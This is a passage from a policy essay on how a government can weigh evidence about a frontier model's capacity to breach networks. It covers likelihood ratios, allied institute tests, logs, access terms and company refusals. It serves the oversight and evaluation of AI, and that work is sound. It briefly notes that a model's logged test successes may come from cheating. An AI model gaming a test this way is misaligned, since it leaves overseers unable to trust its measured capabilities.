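The minister now asks about hospitals and power companies, whose networks have security staff and monitoring. The company told officials at the briefing that its model cannot breach defended networks, and the system card reports ten failed attempts to breach one such network.

Suppose the officials start at even odds that the company's claim is true. If it is, the model was certain to fail all ten attempts. But the company allowed few tokens per attempt, so the officials think a model that could breach defended networks would have had an 80% chance of failing all ten. The likelihood ratio in favor of the claim is therefore 1/0.8, or 1.25. The briefing only repeated what the card reports, so it adds no further evidence.

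The ally's simulated network had no defenders, so that test is weak evidence about this claim. If anything, the four successes count slightly against it, because a model that can take over weak networks is more likely to be able to breach strong ones. With a ratio of 0.9 for the ally's test, the odds end at 1.125 to 1, or 53%. The file has changed the probability of this claim by three percentage points, whereas it raised that of the first claim from 20% to 88%.

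Real ministries were in a similar position in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete The Last Ones. That range was undefended, so the result couldn't show whether models would fail against a better-protected network.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the better-protected Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of doing that. The 78% figure applies only to that range and set-up.

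### Relying on an ally's tests

Most of the ministry's confidence in the first claim comes from the allied institute. Competent testers can get different results from the same model, so the ministry has reason to examine the institute's methods, just as drug regulators examined each other's inspectorates before accepting their reports.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the group of government bodies now called NAAIMES, tested Llama-3.1 405B, a downloadable model, in its first joint exercise. American, British and Singaporean testers ran the model on a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet the model's scores differed between teams by more than five percentage points.

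The teams then shared their code and logs. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%. More than 60% of the mistakes Singapore had first counted against the model came from the test set-up.

A reading test produced a larger difference, caused by prompting rather than a bug. The American team scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had spent more time improving their prompts and let the model reason step by step, while the other two gave it basic instructions. An official who compared a British score for one model with an American score for another could mistake a nine-point difference caused by prompting for a difference in the models' ability.

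The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents and involved every member of the network except the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model handled fraud and privacy tasks safely 57% of the time in English but 47% in Farsi. An ally's test of safeguards may not apply to the ministry's citizens if they don't speak the ally's language.

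In the hacking part of that exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on two public collections of tasks. The choice of collection affected the scores more than anything else the testers varied. With the same settings, one model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the easier collection and 11% on the harder one. An ally's report that "the model completed most of the hacking tasks" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it also names the tasks.

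The testers also found many failures that may not have been the models' fault. On the easier collection, a keyword search found signs of a problem with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the test computer couldn't download a file that the models needed, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures out of ten. Seah and colleagues think stronger models would probably have worked around such problems, but that the scores may be too low.

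Even a careful summary can contain mistakes. In the detailed results, one model performed worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, while the other was largely unaffected. The list of key findings swaps the two models. A ministry that received only that list would have chosen the wrong settings for its own tests.

For these reasons the ministry should ask the ally for its raw logs. Logs can also reveal successes that the model achieved by cheating.

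The ministry can estimate how much the logs affect its conclusion. Suppose that, without them, officials think there is a 10% chance that the ally's test had a hidden fault, such as an answer the model could look up. If it did, a model without the ability would still produce the reported result 80% of the time. Allowing for this possibility lowers the ratio for the ally's test from 10 to about 5.3, and the final probability from 88% to 80%.

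The ally may be unwilling to send logs that contain working attacks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends withholding such details from the public but allows evaluators to share them securely with trusted governments, such as members of the international network. The invented country isn't a member, so it would need its own agreement. Its officials could also read the logs at the institute, or ask the institute to run a few of the ministry's own tasks.

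Shared methods also help, though governments have agreed on only some of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) recommends in its July guidance that testers always score different models' answers the same way, but it allows different prompts if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results. The ministry needs all three, so it should ask for the ally's full test plan, not just an assurance that the ally followed the guidance.

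The ally should also disclose the terms of its access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that evaluators have no shared understanding of what "sufficient" access means, and that the EU's code of practice requires "appropriate access" without defining it. An institute that reports "pre-release access" might have had six weeks with the filters off or five days with them on. Failing to find a dangerous capability is much weaker evidence of its absence in the second case.

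Finally, the ministry needs to know whether the company can stop the ally from publishing. If the ally ran one test and published it, a veto doesn't change what that result means. But if the ally ran ten tests and the company approved three for publication, the ministry has the same problem as a visitor who sees only the best recording. If the company has a veto, the ministry can also infer very little from the ally's silence about a new model.

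If the ally meets these conditions, the ministry can use its result instead of running its own test. Repeating the same tasks with the same prompts would mostly confirm that the ally's report was correct. The ministry would learn more by testing something the ally didn't, such as whether the model can breach a defended network.

### What to write down

Suppose the ally sends its logs and the officials find no faults. The ministry could then write this finding:

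> The model can probably take over small, weakly defended networks without human help. As of 20 October, we put the probability at 88%, up from 20% before we saw any evidence. This finding applies to the checkpoint of 14 September, with safeguards off and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The company reports 6 successes in 20 attempts. On 6 October we watched a recording of one success, which the company had chosen. The allied institute tested the model through an API from 1 to 12 October and reports 4 successes in 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of 12% to 74%. We read the logs of those ten attempts and saw no human help or cheating, but we have not used the model ourselves. We infer that real office networks are similar enough to the institute's simulation for the result to apply to them. We do not know whether the model can breach a defended network. We would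 lower the probability if the model repeatedly failed on copies of real office networks. This finding lapses on 20 January, or earlier if the company replaces the checkpoint.

Separating what officials observed from what others told them prevents a common error, in which "the company reports" becomes "we know" as staff copy a sentence from one memo to the next. It also lets an official in a third country see that this finding and the ally's report rest largely on the same ten attempts, and count those attempts only once.

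The logs show that the model took over a simulated network, but nobody has observed it taking over a real one. The ministry should state openly that any claim about real networks is an inference, because that inference is the part of the finding most likely to be wrong.

ISED also recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the limits of its results and any conflicts of interest. The ministry should therefore disclose whether its government buys products from the company, and ask the ally whether its government does too. The ministry may also need a separate public version of the finding that leaves out anything an attacker could use.

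The expiry date matters most for the sentence about defended networks, because the four successes will remain true of the September checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues recommend scheduled reviews, plus extra ones after major events such as a new release or a serious incident. AISI's Zero Energy result was such an event. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The invented ministry should also revisit its finding, even if the result came from another company's model, because a rival's success makes it more likely that the model it assessed can breach a defended network too.

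### When the company refuses better access

The ministry now asks the company to allow a test on a defended network, and the company refuses. The ministry can act on the evidence it has, wait for better evidence, or treat the refusal itself as evidence.

The case for acting is strongest when precautions are cheap. Suppose a €2 million programme to help small offices install updates and keep backups would prevent €20 million of damage if the first claim is true. The programme is worth funding if the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true, so the ministry could have started it before the briefing.

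A more expensive measure needs better evidence. If replacing old network equipment would cost €50 million and prevent €60 million of damage, the probability has to exceed 83%. The ministry's 88% meets that threshold, but it would have had only 80% without the ally's logs. Officials can use this calculation to decide which evidence is worth negotiating for.

The main argument against acting on weak evidence is that some decisions are hard to reverse. The company may also have supplied most of the evidence and may profit from the warning. If the warning is wrong, hospitals and businesses may ignore the next one.

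Waiting makes sense if better evidence is likely soon, for example because a downloadable model of similar ability is expected within months. Political obstacles can also disappear, as they did for AISI in October 2026.

Delay has risks, because attackers won't wait for the ministry and its access to a model can get worse as well as better. RUSI notes that the American directive of June 2026 showed allied users that they could lose a model overnight. A ministry that decides to wait should set a date for its decision and take cheap precautions in the meantime. If it already has some access, it should run its most important test first.

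The third option is to count the refusal as evidence about the model. Suppose the company would refuse a test on a defended network 90% of the time if its model could breach one, and 60% of the time if it couldn't. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the model can't breach a defended network is then 60/90, or about 0.67, which lowers the probability of that claim from 53% to 43%. If officials never drew such conclusions, a company could avoid every embarrassing result without penalty by refusing every test.

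However, companies often refuse access for reasons unrelated to a model's capabilities. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI in September 2026, the request covered weak models as well as strong ones, so a refusal like that has a ratio close to 1. RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A small ministry may get a refusal because the company has no engineers to spare.

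The ministry can narrow down why the company refused by asking for the reason in writing and by asking other governments whether it refused them too. A refusal needs more explanation from a company that shared its last three models than from one that never shares any. The ministry can also make an offer that meets the stated objection. For example, if the company says it has no staff available, the allied institute could run three sealed tasks through its existing access. If the company refuses that too without giving a new reason, the second refusal is much stronger evidence than the first.
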